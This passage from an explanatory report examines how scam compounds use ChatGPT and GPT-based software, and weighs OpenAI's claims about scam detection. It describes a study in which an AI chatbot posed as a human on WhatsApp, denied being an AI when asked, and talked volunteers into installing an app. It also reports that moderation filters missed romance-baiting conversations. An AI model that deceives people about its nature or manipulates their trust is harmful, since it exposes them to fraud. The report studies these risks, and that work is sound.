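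Users also translated discussions about work permits and visa overstays. Workers whose visas have expired have a reason to avoid the police, which makes it harder for them to ask for help. The most direct signs of coercion were conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts, and about whether trafficked people forced to work in scams could face criminal charges. The questions about penalties in the Myanmar case did not mention trafficking.

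Amnesty International treats forced criminality as a kind of forced labour with the same legal definition, which requires coercion, whether or not the work is legal. Debts and fines alone do not prove coercion, since an employer can exploit workers who are still able to leave. Detention would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not publish the conversations that referred to it. It also did not say who typed them, which matters because a manager reporting an escape would use many of the same words as a worker planning one.

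Since OpenAI could not determine individual workers' circumstances, it could not rule out a mix of willing scammers, captives, and people who came willingly but then could not leave.

OpenAI banned the network's accounts and shared information with unnamed "relevant authorities". If these included Cambodian authorities, captive workers could not count on being treated as victims. Amnesty International interviewed 73 survivors of the country's compounds and judged that all of them met the international definition of a trafficking victim, but none had been officially recognized as one.

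## Does AI only speed up old scams, and is ChatGPT used more to detect them?

Based on its scam cases, OpenAI thinks AI mostly helps scammers do what they already did, only faster, and estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than scammers use it to commit them.

### "Evolution, not revolution"

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that most of the scam activity it had disrupted added AI to existing methods, and that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI primarily "as a scaling and efficiency tool". Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’* quotes two OpenAI investigators from a press call about the report. Ben Nimmo said the title phrase still held true, though evolution moves fast in AI. Michael Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering, said his team had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case. Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's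 lead scams investigator, repeated the judgment in 2026. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, he says the most common misuse is still basic translation.

The published cases support the claim about playbooks, since activation fees, invented trading profits and fake lawyers are all older than ChatGPT. They offer much less support for calling the gain from AI "incremental". To measure that gain, OpenAI would need to know how many targets a worker could handle, or how much money a network took, before and after the network started using AI. Its scam cases contain no such comparison. In February 2026 OpenAI judged that how a scam reaches people plays a significant part in its success, however much the scammers use AI, but acknowledged that its evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

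### What former workers describe

Some former compound workers say they used ChatGPT for more than translation. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes the work of Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan who spent four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He had to find American estate agents on property websites, pose as a wealthy investor and persuade them to put money into cryptocurrency. He sometimes claimed to be a cattle rancher from Texas and sometimes a soybean producer from Alabama, and used ChatGPT for the local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular town, he pasted the question into the chatbot and used the reply.

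Okindo's bosses gave him a script that set out the scam day by day over a week, so the method was old. But no script could cover every question an estate agent might ask about house prices, and Okindo believed a single slip would give him away. With ChatGPT, he could pass as a Texan to agents whose job is to know the local market, even though he was on his first trip abroad.

Reuters could not verify all the details of Okindo's account. An anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers. Reuters also interviewed two Burmese men, one of whom said ChatGPT had let him court dozens of romance-scam targets at once. OpenAI told Reuters that it works to stop such misuse, but declined to discuss Okindo's account further.

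### Software with the models built in

Okindo copied and pasted, but some compounds have bought software that removes this step. In *Deceptive by Design*, written for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools. Scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had told C4ADS and the Associated Press that they used the tools.

One product, KT Smart Translation, works with 14 social media and messaging platforms. It combines ChatGPT with three other translation services to cover more than 100 languages, and it can translate stored chats into Chinese for supervisors to read. It also has a role-playing chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker can give the chatbot information about a profession, which it retains, and it then suggests replies that suit the character.

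The other set, called 007TG, included a program that gathered conversations from 15 platforms on one screen and used OpenAI's models to draft replies. Its designers also wanted it to show whether a colleague had already contacted the same person. Another 007TG program, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of employees' desktops and produced reports on their behaviour. Its code could call more than 20 AI models and providers, so a customer banned by one company could easily switch to another.

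Di Girolamo relied on the makers' own websites, a job advert for a programmer and the parts of the code that C4ADS could read. These sources are good evidence of what the software offered, but weaker evidence of how much scammers used each feature. The products had legitimate uses too, and their makers marketed them to Chinese businesses expanding abroad. 007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers.

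The Associated Press (AP) and the documentary series FRONTLINE published their part of the investigation in June 2026. AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. That is almost 1,700 a day, so he can have sent most of them little more than a greeting.

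AP reported that ChatGPT had the most prominent role in the two software suites, followed by Google's Gemini. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. That figure covers all their earnings, and some of them would have earned a good deal without the software. AP found no evidence that the technology companies had broken the law. OpenAI and Google said they had robust programmes against such abuse, and OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its information. Banning even three accounts could affect many scammers, because one account with programming access can serve every customer of a software product, but OpenAI did not say whose accounts they were.

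### Could a chatbot do the scammer's job?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined how scammers use AI now and how they could use it. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers and the others included managers, smugglers and money launderers. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty mentioned instructions to hide their location with a VPN. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

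The common uses resembled those in OpenAI's reports: polishing a message's tone, translating it, and drafting a reply from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described early attempts at automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam in which AI did all the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to the models.

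Much of the work could be automated, since most of it is chatting. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust, and senior staff then took over to extract money. The paper's abstract applies the 87 percent to scam labour in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that.

To test whether an AI could do this work, the researchers asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was a program running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in support. The program added typing errors and delays to its messages, and it denied being an AI if anyone asked. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

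On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of volunteers (roughly ten people) and the human partners with 18 percent (roughly four). The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it at least 70 percent of their messages.

A difference of about six people is weak evidence for a general claim, and the requests differed: the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motives. Nobody lost money, and the volunteers, unlike strangers who receive a text message, had agreed to keep talking. Still, the experiment shows that a model from early 2025, which is now old, could hold people's trust for a week while posing as a human.

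### When faster work becomes a new capability

Whether this is a new capability depends partly on whether we consider the individual worker or the gang. A worker who knows no Turkish can't defraud a Turkish pastry chef without translation, so translation gives that worker a new ability. Before ChatGPT, the gang could already have hired a Turkish speaker or used Google Translate, so AI gave it a cheaper way to do the same thing, with more convincing messages.

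Lower costs can still change whom a gang targets. Suppose a worker costs a compound $600 a month and one approach in 2,000 leads to a payment of $500. At 2,000 approaches a month, the compound loses $100. If software lets the same worker make 10,000 approaches with the same success rate, the compound takes in $2,500, leaving $1,900 before paying for the software. The scam is the same, but it becomes profitable to approach people who were once too poor or too sceptical to be worth the effort. Koorimannil's targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan.

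OpenAI is therefore right that the scams are old, and its phrase "scaling and efficiency tool" is consistent with large effects. Flossman's word "incremental" probably understates the change for gangs that use the software AP and C4ADS found. OpenAI's own "Date Bait" case was already partly automated.

### Three versions of one ratio

OpenAI estimated in its late September 2025 newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, that scam checks accounted for around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month worldwide. It also reported that for every attempt by a scammer to misuse ChatGPT, three people were using it to protect themselves. The newsletter attributes both figures to Stubbs.

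Stubbs told an online OpenAI event on 1 October that there were three times more scam-detection "interactions" than attempts at misuse, according to Dreazen (2025) in *Event Recap*, the company's write-up. OpenAI then estimated in its October report that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams.

Counting people, interactions or uses can give different results, because one worried person might send six messages about a single suspicious text, and one scammer might make a hundred requests in a day. "Up to" also makes three a maximum, so the true ratio could be two, or one. Scripps News left out "up to" when it reported the figure.

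OpenAI has not explained the calculation. The October report's summary links to the newsletter beside the ratio, but the newsletter gives no method. The scam cases OpenAI published in February 2026 and the Poipet case it published in July contain no newer figure, so the estimate is now more than a year old.

### What the figures imply

If OpenAI measured both scam checks and scam activity in messages, 15 million checks a month and a ratio of three to one would imply 5 million scam messages a month, or at least 5 million if that ratio is a maximum.

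Both numbers are tiny compared with ChatGPT's total traffic. The working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and outside economists, estimated that users of the consumer versions sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 78 billion a month. Scam checks would then be about one message in 5,200, and scam messages one in 15,600. At this scale, if a filter wrongly labelled even one innocent message in 10,000 as part of a scam, it would produce 7.8 million false cases a month, more than the 5 million real ones.

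Five million messages a month also looks low next to the evidence from the compounds. Only 20,000 workers would reach that total if each sent ten messages a day for 25 days a month. Di Girolamo writes of hundreds of thousands of scammers in compounds, and all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked used ChatGPT daily. Those 34 can't be taken to represent the whole industry. But if 100,000 workers sent messages at this rate, the total would be 25 million a month, and scammers would be using ChatGPT more than people checking for scams do.

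### Misuse that OpenAI may not count

OpenAI can count only the misuse it recognises. Someone who asks whether a pasted text message is a scam makes the purpose of the request clear, while a scammer who asks for a translation does not, and such requests fall into what OpenAI describes as a gray zone. A count based on message content is therefore likely to find a larger share of the scam checks than of the scams. Outside information prompted the investigations into the Poipet network and the three accounts banned after AP's enquiry, so OpenAI's own systems had not dealt with either by then.

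OpenAI's estimate may also omit use of its models through other companies' software. A worker using KT's role-playing chatbot, for example, reaches GPT-4 without opening ChatGPT. The estimate refers to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not said whether it includes requests made through such products.

Even in a perfect count, one use of ChatGPT for a scam would not be equivalent to one use to check for a scam. A scammer can send a single text message written by ChatGPT to thousands of phones, while a scam check usually protects one person. But a romance scammer may need hundreds of translations to defraud one man, and a single check could protect his savings.

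### What a scam check is worth

According to Dreazen, Stubbs argued at the October event that an easy checking tool that everyone carries would prevent far more harm than OpenAI could by banning scammers. He may well be right, because banned networks come back, and a warning to the target works whichever company's model the scammer used. But his argument depends on whether people check before they pay and whether the answer they get is correct, not on the ratio.

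People generally check whether something is a scam when they already have doubts, and a skilled romance scammer spends weeks removing those doubts. In a poll of 1,034 American adults in OpenAI's newsletter, 36 percent had used AI to help spot a scam. Only 16 percent of older Americans had, though they worried more about scams.

OpenAI has aimed much of its anti-scam work at this older group. In September 2025 it began a multi-year programme with AARP, an American organisation for older people, and a year later the two launched free workshops in ten American communities, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Brings AI Scam Training to Older Americans* (2026). In December 2025 it joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a nonprofit alliance of companies, governments and consumer groups, according to GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member*. The alliance's Scam.org,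 which OpenAI helps power, opened in March 2026 and offers advice, scam checks and a way to report scams in more than 50 languages. GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Launches Scam.org with OpenAI and Key Partners* (2026) describes the site as accessible to 97 percent of internet users, a figure based on the languages it covers, not on how many people use it.

There is much less evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that, in every scam operation in its report, it had seen ChatGPT help people correctly identify the scam. It did not say how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured someone or raised a false alarm about a genuine job offer.

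Gressel and colleagues tested the automatic filters that developers use to screen messages for harmful content. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations in each of four categories, and counted a conversation as flagged if any message set off the filter.

| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
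| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All the flags on romance-baiting conversations were mistakes, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment. The conversations covered only the friendly stages, before anyone mentioned an investment, and Gressel and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google designed their filters to catch abusive language, not fraud. The result helps explain how a romance scam could escape automatic screening, but it is little evidence of how ChatGPT would answer a worried relative who pasted in the same conversation and asked about it.

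*Fraud-R1* (2025), an independent benchmark, comes closer to that situation. It tested 15 language models on more than 8,500 fraud cases over several rounds, each adding pressure such as urgency or an emotional appeal. The models had particular trouble with fake job postings, which are how many task scams begin. They also had particular trouble when playing a character, which a scam check does not involve. Their performance differed substantially between English and Chinese. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do considerably better.
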